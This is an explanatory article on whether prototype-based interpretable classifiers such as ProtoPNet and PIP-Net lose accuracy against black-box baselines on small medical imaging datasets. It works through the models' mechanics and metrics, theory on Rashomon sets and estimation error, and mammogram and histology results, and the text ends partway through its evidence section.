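# Do Prototype-Based Interpretable Models Lose Accuracy on Small Datasets?

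## How a prototype model classifies, and how its accuracy cost is measured

A prototype-based model is a classifier, usually a neural network, that makes its prediction by comparing the input with examples learned from its training data. The examples may be whole cases or small parts of images, such as the head of a bird or the ragged edge of a tumour. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to these examples, so a user can see how much each one contributed. By contrast, researchers call an ordinary neural network a black box because its last layers combine hundreds of numbers that don't correspond to anything a person could name.

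Interest in prototype models is strongest where someone has to answer for a decision, especially in medicine, where labelled data is often scarce. Requiring a network to classify only by comparing inputs with prototypes may reduce its accuracy. Whether it does so on small datasets depends on exactly how the network is restricted, and on what counts as a loss of accuracy and as a small dataset.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, and demonstrated it on photographs of birds and cars. Most of the other designs are based on it.

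### One image through ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet consists of a backbone, a prototype layer and a final linear layer. The backbone is a standard convolutional network with two small extra layers on top. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, each with D numbers (128, 256 or 512 in the bird experiments). Each of these 49 vectors, which Chen and colleagues call patches, describes one region of the image. A prototype is another vector of length D, so the network can measure the distance between any patch and any prototype.

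For prototype pⱼ the prototype layer computes the squared distance to every patch z, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps only the largest:

sⱼ = max over z of log [ (‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch coincides with the prototype. The score approaches zero at large distances and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. Because sⱼ is the maximum of the 49 similarities, it measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the image, but not how often it occurs. Position matters only for display, where the similarities are overlaid on the image as a heat map.

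The final layer then gives each class k a score, with no constant term:

score(k) = Σⱼ w(k,j) · sⱼ

A softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. With ten prototypes per class, a model of 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, and its final layer receives only the image's similarity to each one. Anything in the image that resembles no prototype therefore cannot affect the prediction.

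In this toy example, a model classifies a mammogram as malignant or benign. It uses a grid of only four patches and two prototypes per class (M1 and M2 for malignant, B1 and B2 for benign). The squared distances below are invented.

| Prototype | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Smallest | Similarity sⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
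| M2 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| B1 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| B2 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The patch closest to M1 is the top right one, which gives a similarity score of log(1.05/0.05), or about 3.04. ProtoPNet starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and any other class. The malignant score is therefore 3.04 + 0.81 − 0.5 × (1.25 + 2.40), or about 2.03, and the benign score is 1.25 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (3.04 + 0.81), or about 1.72. The softmax converts these scores to a 58 per cent probability of malignancy. To explain the main reason for the result, the model would show the user the top right patch of the mammogram next to the training image from which M1 comes.

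### The three training steps

In the first step, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final layer stays fixed at its starting weights. The loss has three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy penalises wrong predictions. The cluster term, Clst, is the average over all training images of the smallest squared distance between any of an image's patches and any prototype of its class. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right class. The separation term, Sep, is the negative of the same average computed with prototypes of the other classes, so lowering the loss pushes patches away from those prototypes. If the toy mammogram were a malignant training image, it would contribute 0.05 to Clst, from M1, the closest malignant prototype, and −0.10 to Sep, from B2, the closest prototype of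 another class.

That second number points to a problem that hardly arises with birds. The separation term penalises a prototype that also occurs in images of another class. A bird species tends to have a distinctive head or wing, but mammograms consist mostly of healthy tissue whether or not they show a tumour, so a benign prototype of healthy tissue will match both kinds. Such prototypes still occur. Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, trained three prototype models on mammograms and found prototypes of normal tissue and black background in all of them.

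The second step is projection. After gradient descent a prototype is a point in feature space that need not correspond to any real image. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch from the training images of its class:

pⱼ ← the patch z, among all patches of class-k training images, that minimises ‖z − pⱼ‖

From then on, the prototype is the feature vector of an actual training patch, and the picture shown to the user depicts what the model uses in its calculation. However, this change moves the prototype away from the position that optimisation found. Each training image of the class supplies 49 candidate patches, so a class with fewer images has fewer candidates.

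How much can such a move matter? Suppose projection shifts M1 so that its smallest squared distance to the toy mammogram rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Its similarity falls from 3.04 to 1.79, the malignant score drops to 0.78, the benign score rises to 2.35, and the prediction changes to benign at 83 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this kind of damage. It covers images that the model classified correctly before projection, and it assumes m′ prototypes per class, weights of 1 within a class and 0 across classes, and prototypes that move only a limited fraction of their distance to the image's patches. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets that fraction. Under these conditions no class score changes for the worse by more than

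Δ = m′ · log [ (1 + δ)(2 − δ) ]

and the prediction stands if the top class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ. The guarantee is weaker than it may look. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2 for every permitted δ, so with ten prototypes per class the lead has to exceed about 14. With two per class, as in the toy case, it has to exceed about 2.8, and the actual lead under the theorem's weights is 0.20. The theorem protects confident predictions and has nothing to offer for borderline ones, which are the ones that decide small differences in accuracy.

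The third step refits the final layer with everything else frozen. It minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the cross-class weights, which drives most of them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull", and they found that the refit also improves accuracy. If the cross-class weights were exactly zero, the distances in the table would give malignant a score of 3.85 against 3.65, so the prediction would still be malignant, but with a probability of 55 per cent. *This looks like what?*, a later survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes the final weights as constrained to be positive, whereas the original method only discourages negative weights.

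Training may repeat the three steps several times. Many later models keep this scheme but change a component. XProtoNet, a model for chest X-rays described by De Santi, Piparo and colleagues (2024) in *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging*, replaces the fixed grid cell with a region whose extent the network learns. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, replace the distance with an angle-based similarity. Their reason is that the original ProtoPNet is hard to train because its results depend heavily on its settings, while the angle-based version is much less sensitive to them. A poor score for ProtoPNet may therefore reflect a poor choice of λ₁ and λ₂ as much as a limit of the design.

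### PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, uses each of the D channels in the backbone's last feature map as a prototype, instead of separate prototype vectors. A softmax across the channels makes the D values at each grid position sum to one, which pushes every patch towards a single prototype. The maximum over positions then gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1. The final layer has no negative weights, and many of them are zero by design. An image that contains none of the relevant prototypes therefore gets scores near zero for all classes, which the user can treat as an abstention.

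PIP-Net's training begins without class labels. The network receives two altered versions of the same image. One loss term rewards it for assigning matching patches to the same prototype, and another requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images. The classification loss is added only after this phase. Nauta and colleagues point out that the first phase could also use unlabelled images, which could be useful when labels are scarce. PIP-Net has no projection step. Each prototype is illustrated by the patches on which it scores highest, but none of those patches is the prototype itself.

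*Knowledge Distillation to Ensemble Global and Interpretable Prototype-based Mammogram Classification Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents BRAIxProtoPNet++, which puts a ProtoPNet and an ordinary black-box classifier, called GlobalNet, on one backbone. An additional loss term penalises the ProtoPNet branch unless its probability for the correct class exceeds GlobalNet's by a set margin (0.2 in the experiments). This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Wang and colleagues also cap the separation term to reduce overfitting. During projection, they never use the same training image for two prototypes. The final prediction is the average of the two branches, so half of it comes from GlobalNet, which has no prototypes and provides no explanation.

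### Few-shot prototypical networks are a different model

The literature contains another "prototypical network", older than ProtoPNet and much used where data is scarce. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, addressed the problem of recognising new classes from one or a few labelled images each. Their network maps every image to a single vector. The prototype of a class is the mean of the vectors of its few labelled examples, and a new image x receives the probabilities

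p(k | x) ∝ exp( −d(f(x), cₖ) )

where f(x) is the vector of the new image, cₖ the mean for class k and d a distance, usually the squared Euclidean one. Training imitates the eventual task in many short episodes. Each episode draws some classes at random, computes their means from a few examples and classifies other examples of the same classes.

The model does not compare parts of images, and no projection ties the mean to a picture that could be shown to a user. Snell and colleagues point out that with squared Euclidean distance the rule is equivalent to a linear classifier on the network's features. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a taxonomy of prototype methods, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) accordingly class it as a model that exposes no visual explanation. Such models are common in medical imaging. Of the 101 papers they analysed most closely, only 26 provide explanations through image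 parts or whole cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations match what the model computes.

Evidence from few-shot networks about small data does not carry over to ProtoPNet, though the two families are easy to confuse on this point. Le and colleagues credit prototype models in general with better use of limited labels, and the works they cite for this include the few-shot network of Snell and colleagues. A few-shot network may still have trained on many images. In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, the model chose among five new classes with five labelled images each and was right 68 per cent of the time, but it had first trained on 64 other classes with 600 images each. A hospital with 300 scans and no large collection of related tasks does not have comparable training data.

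### What counts as a cost

The accuracy gap is the score of a black-box baseline minus the score of the prototype model on the same test data, so it is positive when the prototype model is worse. The gap depends on the choice of baseline and test data as well as on the prototype model.

The baseline should have the same backbone as the prototype model, with an ordinary classification layer in place of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues made this comparison, using the same augmented training images for both models, when they reported a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points on birds. A baseline with a weaker backbone can hide the loss, as in the mammogram results of Pathak and colleagues. On the public dataset CBIS-DDSM, a ProtoPNet with the recent ConvNeXt backbone reached an AUC (a measure of ranking explained below) of 77, while the plain ConvNeXt reached 80 and an older network, EfficientNet,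 reached 76. The prototype model scored three points below the plain ConvNeXt but one point above EfficientNet, mostly because ConvNeXt is a better backbone.

For a hybrid such as BRAIxProtoPNet++, the accuracy gap depends on which output is subtracted from the black-box score. On a large private set of screening mammograms, Wang and colleagues measured an AUC of 89.62 for a plain EfficientNet and 90.68 for their full model with the same backbone, a gap of −1.06. The model's prototype branch alone scored 89.55, a gap of 0.07, and an original ProtoPNet scored 88.30, a gap of 1.32. Only the last two gaps measure the accuracy of classifying by prototypes, and the prototype branch was trained with help from a black-box teacher.

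Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when one class is rare. In the test set of Wang and colleagues, 806 of the 22,525 images are cancer images, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would be right 96 per cent of the time. Medical researchers therefore prefer two other measures.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply AUC by 100, so one "point" is 0.01. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not require a cut-off between positive and negative.

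F1 does need one. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a model flags 24 images, 16 of them correctly, and misses 4 others, its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.73. A program that always answers "no cancer" gets an F1 of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

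The gap between two models can differ sharply between AUC and F1 and can vary across training runs, so it is hard to interpret without its metric and its spread. On VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese dataset with five grades of suspicion, Pathak and colleagues report ProtoPNet four points behind ConvNeXt in AUC (79 against 83) and fourteen points behind in F1 (58 against 72), each averaged over the classes. Over three training runs, ProtoPNet's standard deviation was 13 points in F1 and one point in AUC. Plausibly, the model ranked cases about equally well each time, but the boundaries between its grades shifted. The settings may also have contributed, since Pathak and colleagues tuned them on the other two datasets.

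### What counts as small

The size of a training set can be measured in at least three ways, which can rank the same datasets differently. The standard bird benchmark, CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 images, nearly four times as many as the mammogram dataset CBIS-DDSM, which has 3,103. But the bird images are divided among 200 species, with about 59 images per species, counting training and test images together. CBIS-DDSM has only two classes, with 1,375 malignant and 1,728 benign images, so it has more than twenty times as many images per class.

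The number of training images per class directly affects prototype models, because projection searches only the images of a prototype's own class. In BRAIxProtoPNet++, each prototype in a class must come from a different training image, so the class needs at least as many images as prototypes. Wang and colleagues used 200 prototypes per class, so a dataset with 150 cancer images would be too small unless one reduced the number of prototypes or dropped the rule.

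Patients are the third unit of dataset size. CBIS-DDSM's images come from 1,566 people, about two images each. CMMD, a Chinese mammography dataset, has 5,202 images from 1,775 people, and VinDr-Mammo has four images for every examination. Two views of one breast show the same tissue and usually the same lesion, so the second view adds less information than an image of a new patient would. The amount of independent information therefore lies between the number of patients and the number of images. If one view of a breast is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the individual, and a model that stores patches of training images might benefit from this more than most models. Pathak and colleagues therefore split CMMD by patient, and Wang and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in both sets.

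The number of images, classes and patients in a dataset leaves out most of the data the usual model has learned from. Chen and colleagues started with backbone weights trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled everyday photographs. Nauta and colleagues and Pathak and colleagues also started with pretrained networks. Training on the small dataset then places the prototypes, sets the final weights and adjusts the existing features. These adjustments are often kept small. When Pathak and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, they kept the backbone fixed for the first five epochs, then trained it at a tenth of the prototypes' learning rate. Some other researchers freeze the backbone throughout training.

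The black-box baseline normally starts from the same pretraining. An accuracy gap measured on 500 images therefore compares two ways of using features learned largely in pretraining, and is little evidence of how either design would perform if trained from scratch on those 500 images. The benefit of pretraining also varies with the subject, since ImageNet contains many photographs of birds and no mammograms.

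## Three views of what scarce data does to a prototype model

Researchers disagree about how small datasets affect the accuracy gap between prototype models and their baselines. Some expect the gap to widen, because a prototype model has more to fit than its baseline and its training is less stable. Others argue that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, whatever the dataset size. An older idea is that prototypes help when examples are few, because a restricted model has less to learn. The three positions imply different learning curves, which plot test performance against training-set size.

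### Scarcity raises the cost

The simplest reason to expect a larger accuracy gap on small datasets is that a prototype model has more weights to fit. Consider a model with two classes and 400 prototypes, each a vector of 128 numbers. Wang and colleagues' mammogram model has 400 prototypes, and the original bird experiments used vectors of 128 numbers. The prototypes hold 400 × 128 = 51,200 weights and the final layer adds 400 × 2 = 800, for a total of 52,000. An ordinary linear layer on the same 128 features needs only 128 × 2 = 256. With 300 training images, the prototype model would have about 173 weights to fit per image, while the linear layer would have fewer than one.

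The count overstates the difference, though. With ten prototypes per class, it falls to 2,600, and if training also adjusts the backbone, both models have millions more weights to fit. Projection also limits each prototype to a patch from its class's training images. A class of 150 images with 49 patches each has 7,350 candidates, so choosing one takes 13 bits, whereas an unrestricted vector of 128 numbers takes 4,096 bits at the usual 32-bit precision. But projection happens after gradient descent has already adjusted the backbone to suit unrestricted prototypes, so it doesn't undo any overfitting there.

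The training procedure is a separate source of trouble. Elhadri and colleagues describe it as a sequence of steps with many hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses) that need careful tuning. Training may therefore take longer and be less stable than for a black box, and poor regularisation can lead to overfitting. Small datasets make the tuning unreliable because the validation set is small too. If a setting's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the validation set has 60 images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so a researcher can hardly tell apart two settings that differ by two points. An ordinary classifier has the same problem but fewer settings to choose.

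These settings can vary widely between kinds of data. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained prototype models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and on sound clips. Their loss adds as many as four weighted terms to the cross-entropy. They took their cluster weights from earlier work, using 0.004 for ECGs and 0.8 for sound, which is 200 times as large. Someone with 300 recordings of a new kind would have little guidance for choosing these weights.

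Projection also needs enough data. Song and colleagues used 14 prototypes per diagnosis and cut their ECG datasets down to as few as 256 recordings. In the smaller subsets, many diagnoses had a single positive example, so all 14 prototypes for each one had to come from one patient's recording. Song and colleagues blame this extreme imbalance for the cases where further training of pretrained prototypes did not help. They also adapted a method that finds prototypes by clustering patches, but it failed to converge on small subsets. Even when a class has more examples, prototypes may collapse onto the same few training images.

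These mechanisms are plausible, but direct evidence that they widen the accuracy gap is harder to find. Elhadri and colleagues, in a survey revised in 2026, write that part-prototype models "have not been tested on small datasets", though it would be fairer to say that they have been tested little, and rarely on purpose. The survey supports this claim with one citation, a 2024 paper on pathology slides, and describes current use as limited to tasks with large training sets. It covers 53 papers from 17 leading venues and leaves out workshops, so it misses much applied medical work. Le and colleagues count 234 medical classification studies that use prototypes of some kind. The standard bird benchmark is also small, measured by the number of images per class.

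Song and colleagues agree that supervised prototype learning depends on large labelled datasets, and they know of no earlier study that systematically varied dataset size. They also trained a black-box classifier with the same encoder, and concluded that with few labels supervised prototypes are as difficult to learn as a black box. Both do badly with 256 recordings. This only partly supports the claim that scarce data increases the accuracy lost by using prototypes, because the prototype model would have to fall further behind the black box as the dataset shrinks.

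### Interpretability need not cost accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin, who also co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, does not claim that every interpretable model matches every black box. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, has more than 130 inputs, but a model of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences has similar error rates on data from one Florida county.

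Rudin's work on failures in New York's electricity grid provides a different argument. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could read the interpretable models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved performance significantly, a benefit that comparing accuracy on a fixed benchmark doesn't measure.

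For images, Rudin makes the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability can be built into a network without losing accuracy. Rudin's example is ProtoPNet, described as approximately as accurate as the networks it is based on, though Chen and colleagues reported losses of up to 3.5 points on birds. Rudin also concedes that constrained problems are generally harder to solve, and that a prototype network is harder to train than an ordinary one because nobody has yet developed equivalent training tricks for it.

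Why should accurate interpretable models exist in so many fields? Rudin's answer is that a finite dataset usually cannot single out one best model. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here F is the set of models under consideration, L̂(f) is the share of training examples that model f gets wrong, f̂ is the model with the fewest training errors, and θ is a tolerance such as 0.01. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under suitable assumptions, simpler models with nearly the same accuracy exist when the Rashomon set is large.

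The proof treats each model as a point, with models that behave alike close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. There are therefore at least as many simple, accurate models as there are non-overlapping balls of this size that fit inside the set. The illustration in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) shows four.

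In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in four steps that noise in the labels makes a Rashomon set large. They cite estimates that between 8 and 38.5 per cent of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

Label noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model misclassifies a fraction e of cases and a fraction ρ of the labels are flipped at random, its measured error becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). With e = 0.10 and ρ = 0.10, measured error rises to 0.18, and the variance of the 0–1 loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.148.

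Higher variance then loosens the link between training error and true error. For all models f that are close to optimal on the whole population, Semenova and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a small probability, no longer a distance)

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2 / 3n) · log(|R| / δ) + √[ (2σ² / n) · log(|R| / δ) ]

where L(f) is the true error, |R| the number of such models and σ² the largest variance among them. Suppose the logarithm equals 10. At n = 400 the noise in the example raises the bound from 8.4 to 10.3 points. At n = 10,000 it raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. Noise and scarcity therefore push in the same direction, and noise does most damage where data is scarce.

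In the third step, the analyst sees the overfitting in cross-validation and switches to a simpler set of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step with decision trees on four datasets, and the best depth fell as they added noise. The last step concerns the Rashomon ratio, their term for the share of models in a set that are nearly as good as the best one. On 19 datasets, this share was larger for shallow trees and for linear models with few features than for more complex models, which makes it more likely that an even simpler good model exists. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) similarly argues that the analyst must simplify when labels are noisy, even if a complex process produced the data.

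The argument is good for trees and linear models on tabular data, but it is harder to apply to prototype networks on medical images. It requires enough noise and a simple model class that can represent the complex one well, and a dataset labeled from biopsies may not have much noise. It also supports *simpler* models, and a network with 400 prototypes is not simpler than a linear layer on the same features. If the data are noisy enough to call for a simpler model, the analyst might do better with the linear layer's 256 weights.

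The third difficulty comes from scarcity itself. Semenova and colleagues distinguish models that do well on the training sample from those that do well on the whole population. When the sample is very small, many models do well on it only because it has too few cases to reveal the bad ones. An interpretable model is then easy to find among them, but its performance on the sample is weak evidence that it will be accurate on new patients.

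Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, reach a similar position by considering what clinicians need. They argue that interpretability has to be part of the design because doctors are unlikely to rely on a model that gives no justification for its output. They recommend prototypes because clinicians already reason from remembered cases. For example, a model might predict intermediate survival because a patient resembles one who died early and another who lived moderately long. They accept that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data. Their example of an interpretable model that matches a black box is a kernel method, not a prototype model. It compares patients by groups of related genes and did at least as well as random forests. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect prototype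 models to be accurate with 300 patients.

### A restricted model has less to learn

Prototypes help with scarce data most clearly in few-shot networks, which average the vectors of a class's examples to form its prototype. Snell and colleagues credit their results to a "simpler inductive bias", meaning stronger built-in assumptions about the solution. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) explains that all the parameters are in the part of the network that turns images into vectors, so the prototypes add no weights.

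A short calculation shows what the averages replace. For an image vector z and a class mean cₖ,

−‖z − cₖ‖² = 2cₖ · z − ‖cₖ‖² − ‖z‖²

The last term is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights 2cₖ and a constant −‖cₖ‖². With two classes and 128 features, ordinary training would have to learn 256 weights, but here the averages determine them. The averages are also stable, since the mean of ten independent examples has a tenth of the variance of a single example.

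Le and colleagues extend the claim to rare diseases, where a model can base its predictions on a few labelled examples. But ProtoPNet learns its prototypes as parameters through gradient descent. They add 51,200 weights in the count above, while prototypes computed as class means add none.

ProtoPNet can still be defended on small data because its preset starting weights, cluster term and reliance only on similarities guard against many of the accidental patterns that an unrestricted network could pick up from 300 images. Experiments are needed to show whether these restrictions make up for the extra weights.

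An extreme version of the idea has been tested in such experiments on tabular data. *Natural Learning* (Fanaee-T, 2024) describes a classifier that keeps one training case per class as its prototype, uses only a few features and fits no weights. For each training case, the algorithm finds the nearest neighbour in the same class and the nearest in the other class. It keeps the features on which the case is closer to the same-class neighbour, then checks how well the two neighbours classify the whole training set on those features alone. It repeats the search with the best pair's features until they stop changing.

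Fanaee-T's 17 datasets suit the question well. Nine contain 10,935 gene measurements for between 542 and 1,545 patients, and seven of the other eight have fewer than 800 cases. On one colon cancer dataset, Fanaee-T's classifier reaches 98.1 per cent accuracy with three genes, where always choosing the larger class would give 81.5 per cent. Fanaee-T reports that the classifier's models vary less than any other classifier's and that it clearly beats decision trees and logistic regression. Yet its average accuracy is 1 to 2 per cent below that of tuned black boxes, and it is comparable to them in only 40 per cent of cases. If having less to learn were the deciding factor, a model this restricted should be the most accurate on data with far more features than patients. The result fits better with the claim that interpretability reduces accuracy only slightly.

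### The three positions as learning curves

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, provide a way to compare these positions. They don't define interpretability. They ask what happens when someone demands it, so that learning has to choose from a subset of the models it could otherwise use. The error of the learned model then splits into two parts:

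error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set, and more data does not reduce it. Estimation error is the learned model's additional error relative to that best model, and it arises because the training sample is finite. If the set has limited capacity, estimation error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

Restricting the set of possible models never lowers approximation error and may raise it, because a subset cannot contain a better model than the full set. A prototype layer does not count occurrences, so if a diagnosis depends on the number of lesions, some error will remain even with a million scans. Elhadri and colleagues add that the layer misses relations between the prototypes it finds. But the restriction can reduce estimation error, because there are fewer ways to overfit. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude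 that a restricted model may do better with a moderate amount of data, and that this advantage disappears once the number of training examples far exceeds the capacity of the full set.

An invented example shows the shapes of the error curves. Each model's error is a + b/√n, where a is the part that stays as n grows and b sets the size of the part that shrinks. The black-box baseline has error 0.10 + 2/√n. The table gives errors in per cent, with the gap to the baseline in brackets, in percentage points.

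| Model | Error | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 2,500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 0.10 + 2/√n | 30 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Prototype model, harder to fit | 0.10 + 3/√n | 40 (10) | 25 (5) | 16 (2) | 13 (1) |
| Prototype model, restricted | 0.13 + 1/√n | 23 (−7) | 18 (−2) | 15 (1) | 14 (2) |
| Prototype model, both costs | 0.13 + 3/√n | 43 (13) | 28 (8) | 19 (5) | 16 (4) |

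If scarce data increases the accuracy lost to interpretability, the prototype model follows the "harder to fit" curve, trailing the baseline by 5 points at n = 400 and by 1 point at n = 10,000. If the benefit of having less to learn is the stronger effect, the model follows the "restricted" curve. It leads by 2 points at n = 400, falls behind at about n = 1,100 and trails by 2 points at n = 10,000. If interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy, the model's curve matches the baseline's. The last row combines a permanent loss with harder fitting, so the gap narrows towards 3 points as n grows.

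The gap between any two such curves is

gap(n) = (a_proto − a_base) + (b_proto − b_base) / √n

When a prototype layer acts only as a bottleneck, a_proto is at least as large as a_base and b_proto is no larger than b_base, so the gap grows with n or stays constant. This goes against a common intuition that a bottleneck hurts most on small datasets. For the gap to close as the dataset grows, b_proto must be larger than b_base, which has to come from harder estimation, as with the 52,000 weights, or from harder training.

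A restricted model can be harder to train even when it needs less data. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a logical formula made of three groups of conditions, at least one of which must hold in full. The formula is short enough to read, and a small number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn it in that form. An efficient algorithm can learn it as a much longer formula, but people can hardly read that version, and learning it takes far more examples. The difficulty of training prototype networks, which Rudin concedes, is a milder case of the same problem. Such training failures add to b if they become rarer with more data, and to a if they persist at every dataset size. A closing gap therefore cannot show whether the number of weights or the training procedure is at fault.

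The theory fits ProtoPNet only loosely. A prototype layer takes the maximum similarity over patches, which the baseline's linear layer on averaged features cannot compute, so prototype models are not a subset of the baseline models. Projection also makes the permitted models depend on the training images. Dziugaite and colleagues assume no such dependence and list it as an open problem.

The rule about bottlenecks also has an exception, which arises when the baseline's set contains a nearly perfect model and the restricted set does not. The baseline's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to C/n, where C is the set's capacity, while the restricted model's may shrink only in proportion to √(C/n). With capacities of 40 for the baseline and 10 for the restricted model, and all constants dropped, the restricted model's estimation error is 5.8 points larger at n = 400 and 2.8 points larger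 at n = 10,000. A pure bottleneck would then produce a gap that narrows as n grows. The exception matters for tasks that a black box can solve almost without error. The mammogram baselines of Pathak and colleagues, with AUCs of about 80 on CBIS-DDSM, are far from that level.

Measuring the gap at one dataset size is not enough to distinguish the three positions. A gap of 5 points at n = 400 fits the "harder to fit" curve and a permanent loss of 5 points (0.15 + 2/√n) equally well. At n = 10,000, the gap would be 1 point if the model is harder to fit and still 5 if the loss is permanent. The measurements at the two sizes have to come from subsets of the same data, because a and b change from one task to another.

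## What small medical datasets show

Most medical studies measure the accuracy gap at only one dataset size, but they can still show whether a prototype model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples must be less accurate than a black box. All the models compared below learned from ordinary class labels, without lesion outlines or other expert markings.

### ProtoPNet on breast images

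In *On the Applicability of Prototypical Part Learning in Medical Images*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues tested whether ProtoPNet, an existing model designed for colour photographs, also works on greyscale X-rays. The task was to tell benign from malignant breast masses in the CBIS-DDSM dataset, using images cropped around the lesion. After removing images with artefacts and balancing the classes, they had 1,056 training images and 262 test images. ProtoPNet and the baseline both used ResNet18, a small standard network pretrained on ImageNet.

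The settings were chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and validates on each part in turn after training on the other four. Each round had 844 original training images, and rotated, skewed, stretched and mirrored copies raised the number to 27,852. The copies teach a network to ignore these distortions, but they show the same lesions, so the training-set size is still 844.

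In cross-validation, ProtoPNet reached an accuracy of 76.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the folds, and ResNet18 was 1.3 points higher at 77.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Carloni and colleagues then retrained both models on the whole training set and ran them on the test images. There ProtoPNet scored 68.5 per cent, 3.1 points higher than ResNet18 at 65.4. ProtoPNet's AUC was also higher, at 0.719 compared with 0.671. The test scores come from one final model of each type, so they have no standard deviation.

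A difference of 3.1 points on 262 images is about eight images. The precision and recall figures imply that ProtoPNet found about 20 more malignant masses and raised about 12 more false alarms. Different cut-offs may explain some of this, but ProtoPNet also had the higher AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

However, the ResNet18 baseline was weak. It scored 65.4 per cent, while Carloni and colleagues cite two other groups that reached 72.2 and 78.0 per cent with ResNet18 on the same dataset, though they prepared it differently. Beating this baseline is therefore poor evidence that prototypes improve on a well-trained ResNet18. Both models' cross-validation scores are also optimistic, because they average the best validation accuracy that each fold reached at any point in training.

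Carloni and colleagues' hyperparameter search confirms that ProtoPNet is sensitive to its settings. Across the 30 configurations they tried, cross-validation accuracy ranged from 57.4 to 76.3 per cent. Every configuration with the higher of two backbone learning rates scored at least 71.8 per cent, and those with the lower rate scored at most 71.3. A team that had tried only the lower rate would have reported an accuracy loss of six points or more. Carloni's doctoral thesis, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (2025), presents the same experiment as evidence that prototype learning is effective, so the two publications count as one result.

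The loss is clearer on tissue samples. In *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, Choukali, Amirani and colleagues (2024) used BreakHis, a collection of microscope images of benign and malignant breast tumours from 82 patients. They took the 1,995 images at the lowest magnification and removed 426 that three pathologists all judged mislabelled. In each of five splits, they trained on 63 to 70 per cent of the remaining 1,569 images, or roughly 1,000 to 1,100 images. ProtoPNet averaged 80.9 per cent accuracy (7.3), 3.9 points below a black-box ResNet-18, which averaged 84.9 (4.1).

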